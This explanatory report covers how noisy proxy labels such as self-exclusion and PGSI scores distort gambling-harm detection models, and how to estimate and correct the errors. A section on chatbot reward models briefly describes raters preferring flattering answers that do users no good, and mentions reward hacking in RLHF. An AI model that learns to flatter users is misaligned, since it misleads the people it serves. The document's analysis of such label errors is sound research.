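Menon and colleagues also found a way to estimate the rates without a reference measure, using the highest and lowest predictions of a model trained on the label. In the example, c is 20% and d is 445/9,000, or 4.94%. A customer who is certain to be harmed has a 20% chance of self-excluding, so an accurate model's highest prediction would be 20%. Its lowest would be 4.94%, for a customer who is certain not to be harmed. Since 6.45% of all customers self-exclude, the base rate of harm must be (6.45 − 4.94)/(20 − 4.94), or 10%.

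The method needs some customers whose records make harm certain and others whose records rule it out. Betting records are unlikely to make harm certain. If the riskiest customers had only a 60% chance of being harmed, the highest prediction would be 14%. The researcher would then conclude that the label's recall was 14% instead of the true 20%, and that 17% of customers were harmed instead of the true 10%.

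One warning sign is an estimate that changes when the researcher adds new inputs, since better information would push the highest prediction closer to c. A single unusual customer can also distort the highest prediction, so Menon and colleagues suggest using the 99th and 1st percentiles instead. In their experiments, which met the method's assumptions fairly well, the estimates were usually close at low error rates and became more scattered as the error rate rose.

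### Comparing several imperfect labels

A gambling operator may have several labels for the same customers, such as self-exclusion, a PGSI score of 8 or more, and a psychologist's rating of their messages. A latent-class model treats harm as a state that nobody recorded. It estimates the base rate of harm and each label's error rates by finding the values that best explain how often each combination of labels occurs.

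Three yes-or-no labels have eight possible combinations. Their shares must add up to 100%, so the data provide seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns, which are the base rate and each label's two error rates. Two labels provide only three numbers for five unknowns, so many answers fit equally well.

The simplest version of the model assumes that the labels' errors are independent of each other among harmed people, and also among unharmed people. For each label, let J be the chance that a harmed person has it minus the chance that an unharmed person does. For self-exclusion in the example, J is 0.20 − 0.049 = 0.151. If π is the base rate, the covariance between labels 1 and 2 is then π(1 − π)J₁J₂, and the same holds for the other pairs. It follows that:

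π(1 − π)J₁² = (covariance of 1 and 2) × (covariance of 1 and 3) / (covariance of 2 and 3)

The right-hand side uses only recorded labels, so the researcher can calculate how informative each label is without knowing who is harmed.

In gambling, the independence assumption looks doubtful. Self-exclusion and the PGSI both depend on a person recognising a problem, so they will tend to miss the same people. If this doubles the covariance between them, the estimated J² doubles for both, making them look better than they are, and halves for the psychologist's rating, making it look worse than it is.

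With three labels, the researcher usually can't tell whether the model is wrong, because its seven unknowns can fit the seven numbers almost whatever the cause. A fourth label provides 15 numbers for nine unknowns, so the researcher can check whether the model predicts the right number of people with each combination of labels. Even if the model fits well, the unrecorded state could be willingness to admit to a problem rather than harm, since that would also make these labels agree. Perrot's French project has self-exclusion histories and PGSI scores for the same gamblers, and interviews with clinicians could add a third label, though an interview also depends partly on what the gambler is willing to say.

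### Correcting the model

Once a researcher has estimated c and d, the simplest correction is to convert the model's predictions. If the model gives a customer probability q of self-excluding, the chance of harm is (q − d)/(c − d). For example, if Ruth's prediction is 10%, c is 20% and d is 4.9%, her chance of harm is 34%. This correction changes the probabilities but keeps customers in the same order, so it can't fix a wrong ranking.

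The conversion can give impossible probabilities, which helps check its assumptions. For example, it would give a customer with a 25% chance of self-excluding a 133% chance of harm. If many customers get results above 100% or below zero, either the estimates of c and d are wrong or the rates differ between customers.

Researchers can also build the correction into training. A loss function measures how far a prediction is from the label, and training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, replaced the ordinary loss with a combination of two losses, one calculated as if the person were harmed and one as if not:

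- For a labelled person: [(1 − d) × loss if harmed − (1 − c) × loss if not harmed] / (c − d)
- For an unlabelled person: [c × loss if not harmed − d × loss if harmed] / (c − d)

In the example, a self-excluder contributes 6.3 times the loss for a harmed person minus 5.3 times the loss for an unharmed one. Everyone else contributes 1.33 times the loss for an unharmed person minus 0.33 times the loss for a harmed one. One in five harmed people self-exclude, and averaging the two formulas in that proportion gives exactly the ordinary loss for a harmed person. Averaging them at the self-exclusion rate of unharmed people likewise gives the ordinary loss for an unharmed person. With enough data, training on the noisy labels with these formulas therefore minimizes the same loss as training on the true labels.

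The proof assumes that c and d are known and are the same for everyone. In their experiments, Natarajan and colleagues instead tuned c and d on held-out data. They reached over 88% accuracy on one artificial dataset in which 40% of the labels were wrong.

Large weights also make training unstable. The guarantee weakens in proportion to 1/(c − d), which is 6.6 here. With the commonly used logistic loss, the corrected loss for a self-excluder has no lower limit. A flexible model can keep reducing it by becoming more certain that each self-excluder in the training data is harmed, although 69% of them are not. A training loss below zero is a sign of this. *High-dimensional Learning with Noisy Labels* (2024) found that when the model had many inputs relative to the amount of data, test accuracy was better with values other than the ones that make the correction exactly right on average.

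### Noisy preferences in reward models

Developers of chatbots face a similar problem when they train on people's preferences. A typical label records which of two answers a person preferred, and an error swaps the two. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of the loss correction for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on these comparisons without a separate reward model. It assumes that every comparison has the same chance ε of being the wrong way round:

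Corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss with the recorded order − ε × loss with the order swapped] / (1 − 2ε)

The guide puts ε between 5% and 20% for most real data. At 20%, the weights are a manageable 1.33 and 0.33. But *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates a wider range of error rates in five public datasets: 1.4% to 6.1% in three of them, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. At 48%, the weights would be about 12 and 11, and small errors in ε would outweigh any useful information in the labels.

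The researchers made these estimates with Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels that contradict a trained model's predictions. A rate near 50% could mean that people chose almost at random or that the model failed to learn what they liked. Nobody compared the flagged labels with a reference measure.

A single value of ε is also unrealistic, because people agree more about some answers than others. Almost everyone will mark down an assistant that books a meeting for 2 pm when the user asked for 10 am, but people may well disagree about whether a distressed user needs practical advice or sympathy. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates separate error rates for each answer. It uses yes-or-no ratings of single answers, such as likes, rather than comparisons between answers.

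Since it is generally impossible to estimate such rates from noisy ratings alone, the method sets aside 5% of the training data with clean labels. A small network estimates how likely each rating is to be wrong in either direction. Training adjusts these estimates until the corrected ratings resemble the clean ones for similar answers. The reward model then learns from a loss corrected in the same way as Natarajan's.

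The table gives R², the share of the variation in the clean test labels that each reward model's scores explained. A negative value means the scores predicted the labels less accurately than assigning every answer the average label would.

| Dataset | No correction | One error rate for all answers | Separate rates for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.19 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
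| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Separate rates improved the result more than a single rate did on all three datasets. When Pan and colleagues used the corrected reward model for PKU-SafeRLHF to train the language model Qwen3-8B, it also scored better on the safety test HarmBench, at 0.79 compared with 0.67 without the correction.

The researchers created the noise themselves, though. They treated the datasets' original ratings as the truth and used another model's predictions to set each rating's chance of being flipped. This is still a harder test than flipping a fixed proportion of comparisons at random, because a single ε can correct that kind of error. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes such random flipping as standard practice.

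Several ratings of each answer can show how much people disagree. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) averages repeated noisy labels to estimate the best AUROC any model could reach. With m labels for each of n cases, the estimate's error shrinks roughly as 1/√m + 1/∛n. Self-exclusion can't provide repeated labels, since each customer either has or hasn't self-excluded, but several psychologists could rate the same customer's messages.

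Repeated ratings don't reveal errors that the raters share. If nearly everyone prefers a flattering answer that does the user no good, the raters will agree and the estimated noise will be low. *CleanRM* suggests getting clean labels from expert audits or repeated annotation. But more ratings of the same kind would show the same preference, and the correction would then train the reward model to match it more closely. To catch the error, the clean labels would have to measure something other than how much people liked the answer, such as whether it helped the user.

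## Finding out who is missing from the labels

Most of these corrections assume that harmed people with a label resemble harmed people without one. This is doubtful in gambling data, because harmed customers differ in whether they ask for help, whether they answer surveys, how much of their gambling one company can see, and what that company has already done about it. Each difference can hide a group of people from the model, and more data of the same kind will not reveal them.

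### Harmed gamblers who don't ask for help

Between 7% and 29% of problem gamblers seek help, depending on the country, according to estimates cited in *Characteristics of Gamblers Who Use the French National Problem Gambling Helpline*. Many wait until they have run out of other options. A model trained on data from people who sought help will therefore learn mostly about late-stage problem gambling.

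In their survey of 997 Swedish online gamblers, Håkansson and Widinghoff found that self-excluders were younger, more often women and more often in psychological distress than other gamblers. But most of the other gamblers had no gambling problem, so some of these differences may come from having one. Håkansson and Henzel found no link between sex and self-exclusion in the general population. To find out who is missing, a researcher should compare harmed gamblers who self-excluded with harmed gamblers who did not. PwC's survey included 137 of the first group and 538 of the second, enough for at least a rough comparison.

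Adding treatment records to a label based on self-exclusion may not find many new people, because most people in treatment would already have self-excluded. *Nationwide, Multioperator Self-Exclusion and Psychiatric Comorbidity in Patients with Gambling Disorder* examined the records of 193 patients at a Swedish addiction clinic. Of the 120 whose records covered the question, 114 had used the national self-exclusion register. Even if none of the other 73 had used it, the 114 would be 59% of all the patients, compared with 20% of the problem gamblers in PwC's survey.

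### Learning from positive and unlabelled examples

A customer without a label may be unharmed, or may have been harmed and not asked for help. Machine-learning researchers call training on such data positive-unlabelled learning, because the model gets some cases known to be positive and an unlabelled mixture of positives and negatives. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, give the example of medical records, which list the illnesses doctors have diagnosed but not the ones a patient is free of.

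The usual starting assumption is that positive cases are labelled at random, each with the same chance c. If so, dividing the model's predictions by c gives the right probabilities. This is the last section's correction with d set to zero. The developer can also estimate the model's recall as the share of labelled people it flags, since they would be a random sample of all the positive cases.

The invented sports bettors and casino players from the last section show what happens when this assumption fails. For simplicity, suppose now that only harmed customers self-exclude.

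| | Sports bettors | Casino players |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Harmed | 500 (50%) | 500 (20%) |
| Harmed customers who self-exclude | 50 (10%) | 200 (40%) |
| Estimated risk if c is 25% for everyone | 20% | 32% |

Of the 1,000 harmed customers, 250 self-exclude, so c is 25%. Dividing by c still leaves the casino players looking riskier than the sports bettors. The recall estimate is also wrong. If a model flags 90% of the harmed casino players and 20% of the harmed sports bettors, it finds 190 of the 250 self-excluders, so its recall appears to be 76%. But it finds only 550 of the 1,000 harmed customers, so its true recall is 55%.

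If the developer knows how likely harmed people in each group are to get a label, weighting can correct the training data. In a method Bekker and Davis describe, if a harmed person has probability e of getting a label, each labelled person counts as 1/e harmed people and 1 − 1/e unharmed people. For example, if one in ten harmed sports bettors self-excluded, each bettor who did would count as ten harmed people and minus nine unharmed people. The minus nine cancels out the nine harmed bettors without a label, who appear in the training data as unharmed.

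The developer has to estimate e, and *PUe* (2026) shows that such estimates cannot be completely free of bias. Small values of e also create large weights, so a few unusual sports bettors could dominate training. If the harmed people in some group never self-exclude, there is nobody in that group to give extra weight to.

Bekker and Davis show that a model still ranks people correctly when their chances of being labelled differ, as long as that chance rises with a person's risk and depends on nothing else. This condition is partly realistic. *Detecting Opioid Use Disorder in Health Claims Data With Positive Unlabeled Learning* notes that doctors are more likely to diagnose patients with severe symptoms, and in PwC's survey, self-exclusion was more common among people with higher PGSI scores. But the opioid paper also mentions stigma, which can keep severe cases out of the records. *PU classification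 under Non-SCAR* (2026) gives another example of unequal chances, with highly active users more likely to get a label than less active ones.

The labels alone also cannot reveal the base rate, the share of all customers who were harmed. The 250 self-excluders could be a quarter of 1,000 harmed customers or half of 500, and the data would look the same. Ramola, Jain and Radivojac (2019), in *Estimating classification accuracy in positive-unlabeled learning*, found that estimates of a model's accuracy can be "wildly inaccurate", depending on how common positive cases are.

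Most of these methods also assume that the error rate α is zero, so they are better suited to labels with fewer false alarms than self-exclusion.

### Checking whether labels are random

Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, propose a statistical test of whether positive cases were labelled at random. The researcher trains a model to predict the label, then forms a group of likely positive cases from the labelled people and the highest-scoring unlabelled ones. The size of this group depends on an assumed base rate. The researcher then repeatedly assigns artificial labels at random within the group and measures how much the people who get them differ from the whole group. If the people with real labels differ from the group much more than this, the real labels probably weren't assigned at random.

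The test is quick, and it can save a developer from an unnecessary correction. When labels were random, a method that allowed for bias was less accurate on several datasets, with 72% accuracy instead of 81% on one set of images. But the test could miss the bias that matters most in gambling. If harmed sports bettors rarely self-exclude, the model gives them low scores, so few of them enter the group of likely positive cases. The test may then find no bias, because it compares the labelled people with a group that is missing the same customers.

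Teisseyre and colleagues also point out that correction becomes impossible if the chance of a label depends on something nobody recorded, such as whether Ruth's husband has opened the bank statements.

Researchers can avoid these problems by directly examining some of the unlabelled people. *Detecting Uncoded Self-Harm in Veterans' Electronic Health Records* used a sample of 1,329,120 American veterans, of whom 24,625 had a diagnostic code for self-harm. The researchers estimated how many of the others had harmed themselves, using *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)*, a method that doesn't assume the labelled cases are a random sample of all cases. Four experts then read the charts of 97 veterans without a code, one at each percentage point of predicted probability of self-harm from 1% to 97%.

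An operator could do the same by interviewing customers across the whole range of risk scores. Choosing them evenly across that range helps check whether a score of 60% means a 60% risk, but it gives a poor count of missed cases. Most customers have low scores, so one interview at the bottom of the range may have to represent thousands of people. The operator should interview more customers there, including some from groups that rarely get a label.

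### Who answers the survey

Surveys can reach harmed people who never self-exclude, but only if those people reply. PwC offered a prize draw for ten iPads and promised not to show anyone's answers to the gambling companies, but only 6.5% of the customers it invited responded. Harmed customers may have been less willing to reply because they felt ashamed, or more willing because the subject mattered to them.

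Let π be the true share of invited customers who are harmed, r₁ their response rate and r₀ everyone else's. The harmed share of the replies is then:

πr₁ / [πr₁ + (1 − π)r₀]

If the two response rates are equal, they cancel and the survey gives the right answer. In PwC's survey, 675 people, or 6.3% of those who replied, scored 8 or more. The table shows what this would mean for everyone PwC invited.

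| If harmed customers replied | Harmed share of invited customers |
|---|---|
| Half as often as others | 11.9% |
| Equally often | 6.3% |
| Twice as often as others | 3.3% |

The highest of these base rates is more than three and a half times the lowest, and PwC's replies fit all of them equally well. With a 6.5% response rate, the people who replied could differ greatly from those who didn't, though this does not prove that the result is wrong.

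Weighting can correct for differences between customers who reply and those who don't, if those differences appear in the operator's records. Suppose an operator invites 8,000 casino players, 15% of whom are harmed, and 12,000 other customers, 5% of whom are harmed. The true share harmed is 9%. If 10% of the casino players reply but only 5% of the others do, casino players are overrepresented and the estimate rises to 10.7%. Weighting each group by its share of the invited customers brings the estimate back to 9%.

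Now suppose that harmed customers in both groups reply half as often as unharmed ones. Among those who reply, 8.1% of the casino players and 2.6% of the others are harmed. The unweighted estimate is 5.7%, and weighting lowers it to 4.8%, further from the truth, because the excess of casino players had partly offset the shortage of harmed people. Weighting works only when harmed and unharmed people in the same group are equally likely to reply.

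Of the people who replied to PwC's survey, 76% placed more than 100 bets a year, compared with 64% of the operators' customers as a whole. But PwC invited only active customers, so the difference could reflect who was invited, who replied, or both. Comparing those who replied with everyone else on the invitation list would separate the two effects. The operators could also check whether the people who ignored the survey had more self-exclusions or failed deposits on record.

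Even a perfect match on these records would leave some doubt. A stronger check is to choose a random sample of people who didn't reply and try much harder to reach them, by phone or with a guaranteed payment. If their PGSI scores resemble those of the people who first replied, the original estimate becomes more credible.

Where researchers recruit respondents matters too. In Australia, *Characteristics and Help-Seeking Behaviors of Internet Gamblers* found a much higher rate of help-seeking among problem gamblers than the usual estimate of about 10%. The researchers suggest this may be because they advertised their survey on gambling help sites.

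### What one operator can see

About 75% of the people in PwC's survey who scored 8 or more used more than one gambling site, compared with 51% of those who scored zero. The higher scorers were also more likely to gamble in betting shops, casinos and other premises (80% compared with 64%). An operator therefore tends to have less complete records for the customers it most needs to understand.

Suppose Ruth loses £150 a month at each of four sites, while another customer loses £400 at one. Ruth loses more in total, but each of her operators sees a fairly light gambler. If she answers the PGSI truthfully, her label will be correct, but it will be paired with a record that shows only part of her gambling. A model trained on many customers like her will learn that light play is sometimes a sign of trouble, and will give higher scores to people who really do gamble lightly, because their records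 look the same.

PwC found some evidence of this. It sorted customers into nine groups by how they bet. Members of the four groups that contained 78% of the problem gamblers typically bet £87 on a day when they gambled, while members of the other five typically bet £15. Problem gamblers in these lighter groups used more sites than PwC would have expected from their PGSI scores and betting groups alone, which suggests that much of their gambling took place elsewhere.

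PwC therefore left the five lighter groups out of the rest of its modelling. This made the training data cleaner, but it also removed 22% of the problem gamblers, including many whom a single operator would find hardest to spot. The later results therefore provide little evidence of how well a model would find these gamblers. PwC recommends studying whether operators could detect problem gambling together, but for privacy reasons it could not link accounts even in its own research.

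Asking customers how many sites they use is easier, but it barely improved the Australian model for sports and race bettors. The number of accounts doesn't show how much a person loses on them. Bank records and the French regulator's data from several operators are better checks, because researchers can use them to compare a customer's play at one site with their wider gambling. If customers who look like light gamblers at one site gamble heavily overall, the model needs the wider records.

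People who use several chatbots create the same difficulty. Someone might spend an hour every night discussing a divorce with each of three chatbots, and each company would see only one of the three hours. If one chatbot encouraged him to take a break and he moved that hour to another, the first company's records would show an improvement. Bank statements would help less than with gambling, since they show at most that he pays for a subscription, not how he uses it.

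### When an earlier intervention changes the data

Records also reflect any steps the operator or customer has already taken to reduce harm. Auer and Griffiths saw this in a 2022 study of casino players who answered the PGSI. They compared how the 945 players with usable answers had gambled in the previous 30 days.

| Average over 30 days | PGSI of 8 or more | PGSI below 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 248 | 697 |
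| Amount deposited | €432 | €631 |
| Amount bet | €3,253 | €7,032 |
| Days gambled | 5.8 | 8.3 |
| Result per gambling day | €68 lost | €4 won |
| Took a break from gambling | 46% | 12% |

The problem gamblers deposited less, bet less and gambled on fewer days. Hopfgartner and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the problem gamblers in this study also lost less money, but the original paper doesn't report total losses. It reports losses per day and per session, and the problem gamblers lost more on both measures.

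Auer and Griffiths think the problem gamblers were less active because many had self-excluded for part of the month. This is plausible, but it may not explain the whole gap. If the two groups were otherwise equally active and a break removed half of a player's gambling days on average, the problem gamblers would have gambled on about 6.8 days, rather than the observed 5.8. Breaks would then explain about three-fifths of the gap. To explain all of it, they would have to remove about 80% of a player's gambling days.

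Some of the problem gamblers may also have run out of money. They ended 78% of their sessions with less than €5 in their accounts, compared with 65% for the others. Comparing only the players who took no break would help separate these explanations, but Auer and Griffiths don't report that comparison.

The sample probably exaggerates the effect. Across both groups, 21% of the players had taken a break in the previous 30 days, whereas 1.6% of the customers in the earlier six-country study self-excluded in a month. These players took the PGSI unprompted, so those looking for ways to control their gambling were more likely to find it.

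A model trained on these data could learn that low activity is a sign of risk. The most important inputs to Auer and Griffiths's best model included the number of gambling days, the amount deposited and the number of breaks. With all three, a model may be able to distinguish a customer who was blocked from one who simply plays little. Without the number of breaks, it might flag someone who bets twice a month for fun and give a lower risk score to someone who gambles every night.

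One remedy is to count only the days on which a customer could gamble. If Ruth plays on ten of the first 15 days of a 30-day month and then blocks herself for the rest of it, she has gambled on a third of the days in the month but two-thirds of the days open to her. Another remedy is to train only on play before the first break, though this provides less data and leaves out customers whose problems developed later.

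### Warnings that look harmful

Warnings can mislead a model in a similar way. Suppose an operator warns 1,000 customers whose play looks dangerous. Without a warning, 30% of them would have a gambling problem six months later, but the warning reduces this to 20%. Among customers who get no warning, 2% have a problem after the same period.

In the records, customers who got a warning are ten times as likely as other customers to have a gambling problem. A model can reasonably use the warning to predict who will have a problem, since the operator had grounds for sending it. But anyone who concludes that the warning caused the problem will stop sending warnings, and the next 1,000 such customers will include 100 more people with a gambling problem.

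Retraining the model creates the opposite error. In the new data, customers who play like this have a 20% chance of a gambling problem, so the model gives them lower scores than before. If the scores fall below the operator's cutoff, these customers no longer get the warning that had reduced their risk.

Using self-exclusion as the label makes the problem worse, because a warning that recommends it can lead more customers to self-exclude. Recorded harm then goes up, while real harm may go down. The label also depends on the operator's warning policy, so a model trained on one year's data may give misleading scores after the policy changes.

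The operator should at least record the date and content of every warning, so that a developer can separate play before it from play after it. To measure the warnings' effect, the operator could delay them for a random group of customers near the cutoff and later compare that group with customers near the cutoff who were warned on time. Delaying a warning to someone in obvious danger would be hard to justify, so this method provides the least information about the most serious cases.

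### People who leave

Some customers stop producing data. They may have recovered, gone broke, moved to another site or died, and an operator often cannot tell which.

Suppose over six months, 200 of 1,000 harmed customers self-exclude, 300 stop logging in without explanation, and 500 keep playing. If the operator counts the 300 as customers who didn't self-exclude, the model learns to treat play like theirs as safer than it is. If the operator removes them from the data, the self-exclusion rate rises from 20% to 29%. The higher rate is accurate only if the 300 would have self-excluded as often as the other 700.

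A better approach is to use the months before customers left and treat what happened afterwards as unknown. This stops the operator from recording a departure as a good result. But it still assumes that, among customers with similar records, those who left would have self-excluded as often as those who stayed. That's probably not true of customers who left because they had no money to gamble with.

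Many self-excluders leave only for a while. In *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling*, 135 of 1,505 Swedish gamblers said they had used the national register, and about 69% of those 135 had chosen six months or less. An operator could invite customers to answer the PGSI when they return, but it would miss those who never come back. The survey also asked whether people had gambled while self-excluded, which a licensed site could not learn from a blocked account.

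Researchers therefore need to follow people outside the operator's records. *Gambling Behavior of Excluded Gamblers in a Multi-venue Exclusion System* surveyed excluded gamblers in Switzerland three times and found that they were still gambling less often, for less time and with less money 12 months later. Surveys can also lose people, because someone who has started gambling heavily again may not want to answer the third one.

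Users who leave can also distort a chatbot company's ratings. Suppose 80 users rate a chatbot four out of five and 20 rate it one, giving an average of 3.4. If the 20 unhappy users leave, the average rises to 4, although the chatbot hasn't improved and nobody is better off. The company could track the ratings of everyone who joined in a given month, including those who later left, and contact a random sample of the people who left to ask how they are.

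## Testing a model trained on proxy labels

Developers usually test a model on the same kind of label they trained it on, so the test has the same gaps as the training data. Many also report the result as a single accuracy figure, which can be misleading even when every label is correct.

### Accurate models that find almost nobody

Ghaharian and colleagues collected accuracy claims from Sustainable Interaction (more than 80%), Mindway AI (87%) and the gambling company Entain (over 90%). These figures don't show that Entain has the best model, because the companies may define risk differently or test on populations with different base rates, and some may not test on new customers. Nobody independent reviews the claims, and a company with a poor result can keep it private.

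A model can also look accurate because it flags almost nobody, as happened in the 2026 study by Auer and Griffiths. The rates they published for their five models are consistent with a test set of 193 people, 29 of whom scored 8 or more on the PGSI.

| Model | Accuracy | Problem gamblers found (of 29) | False alarms (of 164) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 67% | 15 | 50 |
| Decision tree | 75% | 9 | 28 |
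| Random forest | 82% | 3 | 8 |
| Gradient boosting | 83% | 5 | 9 |
| Support vector machine | 83% | 1 | 5 |
| Flagging nobody | 85% | 0 | 0 |

Of the five models, the least accurate found the most problem gamblers, and none was as accurate as flagging nobody would have been. Auer and Griffiths acknowledge the problem, but they put the accuracy of flagging nobody at 83%, which is the figure for their whole sample.

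The logistic regression and the random forest ranked people about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.78, so most of the difference between finding 15 people and finding three comes from the cutoff. With a lower cutoff, the random forest would have found more problem gamblers but raised more false alarms, and its accuracy would probably have dropped. When problems are rare, a vendor can improve its accuracy figure just by flagging fewer people.

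### From the test sample to the whole site

About 17% of the people in this study's modelling sample scored 8 or more. Auer and Griffiths cite much lower estimates for some products, such as 2% for people who buy lottery or raffle tickets, and a site with many lottery players could easily have a base rate of 3%. If the model has recall r and wrongly flags a share f of everyone else, its precision at base rate π is:

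πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

For the logistic regression, r is 15/29, or 52%, and f is 50/164, or 30%. The table applies these rates to 10,000 customers.

| Base rate | Problem gamblers flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% (online casino and slots players) | 828 | 2,561 | 24% |
| 3% | 155 | 2,957 | 5% |
| 1.4% (all adults) | 72 | 3,006 | 2% |

If 3% of customers had a gambling problem, 19 out of 20 flagged customers would not have one. For half of the flags to be right, the model would have to wrongly flag only 1.6% of customers without a problem, instead of 30%.

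The test set had only 29 problem gamblers, so the true recall could be anywhere from about 34% to 69%. The true false alarm rate could be anywhere from 24% to 38%. Across these ranges, precision at a 3% base rate would stay between about 3% and 8%. A more serious concern is that both rates might differ on another site. A site with few problem gamblers probably has many light players, and the model might wrongly flag them less often than it did the non-problem gamblers in this study.

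Low precision matters more if the operator has to phone all 3,112 flagged customers or takes away their bonuses than if it only sends them a message about deposit limits. Ghaharian and colleagues warn that customers who get needless interventions may stop trusting them and move to another site. Operators can also be fined for missing someone at risk. In March 2025, Britain's regulator fined Corbett Bookmakers about £0.7 million, partly because it failed to identify a customer as possibly at risk after they had staked £23,674 in 13 days.

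Gamblers seem more worried about missed cases than about false alarms. In the Canadian survey by Murch and colleagues, they rated 36 hypothetical detection tools. When judging how well a tool worked, they gave more weight to finding people with a problem than to clearing everyone else. They also gave lower ratings to tools that made more mistakes for older or younger people. Almost no existing system has been tested for this kind of unfairness.

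The survey's minimum standards of 74% and 69% are actually averages over the tools that the researchers' statistical model predicted people would comfortably accept, so some acceptable tools must have scored lower. They also rest on only 132 of about 3,800 ratings, from 22 people. At a 3% base rate, a tool that exactly met both standards would have a precision of 7%.

### Inactive players in the Quebec sample

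Among the PGSI models that rely on account data alone, the one from the 2023 study of Loto-Québec customers has the highest AUROC, at 0.84. Hopfgartner and colleagues suggested in 2024 that inactive players may have inflated it. Customers needed at least one bet in the previous 12 months to be in the sample, so someone could qualify with a lottery ticket bought eight months before answering the PGSI. A model can easily rank that person below a problem gambler who played the night before, and easy comparisons like this raise the AUROC.

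An invented example shows how much including inactive players can raise a model's AUROC. Suppose the AUROC is 0.73 among people who gambled in the past month, and the model ranks problem gamblers above inactive players 98% of the time. If 44% of the people without a problem are inactive and all the problem gamblers are active, the overall AUROC is 0.56 × 0.73 + 0.44 × 0.98, or 0.84. The model would be no better at identifying problem gamblers among active players, which is what an operator needs it to do.

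The criticism is plausible, but Hopfgartner and colleagues could not test it because they did not have the Quebec data. The French study of poker players and bettors reached an AUROC of 0.82 using only people who had gambled in the past 30 days, so a high AUROC doesn't require including inactive players. Some inactive players may also be problem gamblers who are taking a break, which would make the task harder.

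The Quebec researchers could settle the question by recalculating the AUROC for recently active players. They could also compare their model with one that ranks people only by days since their last bet. Heirene and colleagues found that this was one of the most useful pieces of account data for predicting PGSI scores in Australia. Hopfgartner and colleagues compared their models with total deposits, which had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.55 in the three countries, so their models had learned something other than who deposits the most.

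### Quebec after 30 months

A model can also become less accurate as gambling changes, but *Development and 30-Month Revalidation of a Machine Learning System* (Murch and Kairouz, 2023) reports almost the same results in two surveys. The Quebec team surveyed 9,145 customers in September 2019 and 11,258 in February 2022. The model correctly identified 81.9% of problem gamblers both times, and the share of other customers it correctly cleared rose from 72.2% to 73.9%.

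*30-Month revalidation to determine the temporal stability of machine learning models* (Murch, Kairouz and French, 2023) reports, however, that both of these rates had changed significantly since the first survey, and that the researchers had to choose new cutoffs to restore them. The near-identical percentages may therefore reflect the new cutoffs.

The researchers think the likely cause was drift, meaning that both the customers' recorded behaviour and their PGSI scores had changed. For example, a new payment method might lead everyone to make smaller, more frequent deposits, which would raise risk scores across the site and flag people who used to be just below the cutoff. If customers' ranking by risk hasn't changed, a higher cutoff fixes the problem. An operator can see the change in deposits in its own records, but it needs new PGSI answers to know where to set the cutoff.

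One measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, improved by about 3% for a PGSI cutoff of 5 and 7% for a cutoff of 8. It summarises precision across all levels of recall. The models may not have got better at ranking people, because precision rises with the base rate, and the same improvement could appear if a larger share of the people who answered in 2022 had a gambling problem. Changing the cutoffs on the models' scores cannot affect this measure, because it already covers every possible cutoff.

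*Online Gambling Detection Systems*, a systematic review, cites this study as evidence that models can lose their validity quickly. That seems too harsh. The 30 months included the pandemic, when casinos closed and more people gambled online, and Murch and colleagues concluded that the models might still work adequately. But the researchers used the PGSI both times, so if the same kinds of people hid their problems in 2019 and 2022, the models would look stable while still missing those people.

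### Other brands and other countries

A vendor that sells one model to many operators needs it to work on customers who weren't in its training data. Hopfgartner and colleagues tested this with casino players from three countries. They trained five kinds of model on players from two countries and tested them on players from the third, then trained the same kinds on a mixture of all three.

| Country tested | Best AUROC without local data | Best AUROC with local data | Models that did better with local data |
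|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.66 | 0.72 | 1 of 5 |
| Britain | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5 of 5 |
| Spain | 0.61 | 0.65 | 4 of 5 |

The conclusion that models carry over between countries holds up, but the AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.66 are modest, and picking the best of five models after the test slightly inflates them.

Their case for training on local data is weaker. In Canada, four of the five models did worse with it, and the best result improved only because of one random forest tested on about 30 people. In Britain, all five improved, but leaving out the British players had cut the training data from about 1,220 people to 458, so the gains may have come from having more examples. Spain is the fairest comparison, because the models trained with Spanish data had slightly fewer examples in total and most still did better. But the Spanish test group had only about 106 people, too few to be confident about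 a difference of 0.04 or 0.05.

In their earlier study of six countries, Hopfgartner and colleagues found that models that predict self-exclusion also carry over reasonably well across countries. This could mean that gambling problems look similar everywhere, or only that the people who use safety tools are similar everywhere.

The evidence on brands is less encouraging. Ghaharian and colleagues cite a comparison of payment records from a casino brand and a sports-betting brand. Two large groups of low-risk customers appeared at both, but the three smaller groups with possible signs of risk, which a detection model most needs to recognise, matched only partly.

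A model can fail because operators offer different features or record data differently, even when their customers gamble the same way. A model trained where customers can cancel a withdrawal may rely heavily on cancellations, which don't exist in places that have banned the feature. One operator may record winning bets as positive numbers and another as negative, and a model trained on one format will produce nonsense when given the other.

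### A shared benchmark

Ghaharian and colleagues argue that researchers can't compare models properly until they all test them on the same data. They propose shared datasets that differ in the period they cover, how regularly the customers play, and the type of gambling. In one example, a model would use a new casino customer's first seven days of play to predict whether that person will score 5 or more on the PGSI six months later.

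Companies could submit predictions for the benchmark's administrators to score against hidden answers. This protects trade secrets, but the administrators can't tell how a company made its predictions. Companies could instead hand over a working model for the administrators to run, which takes more engineering. A regulator could force operators to supply the data, and an independent research institute could collect it from several countries.

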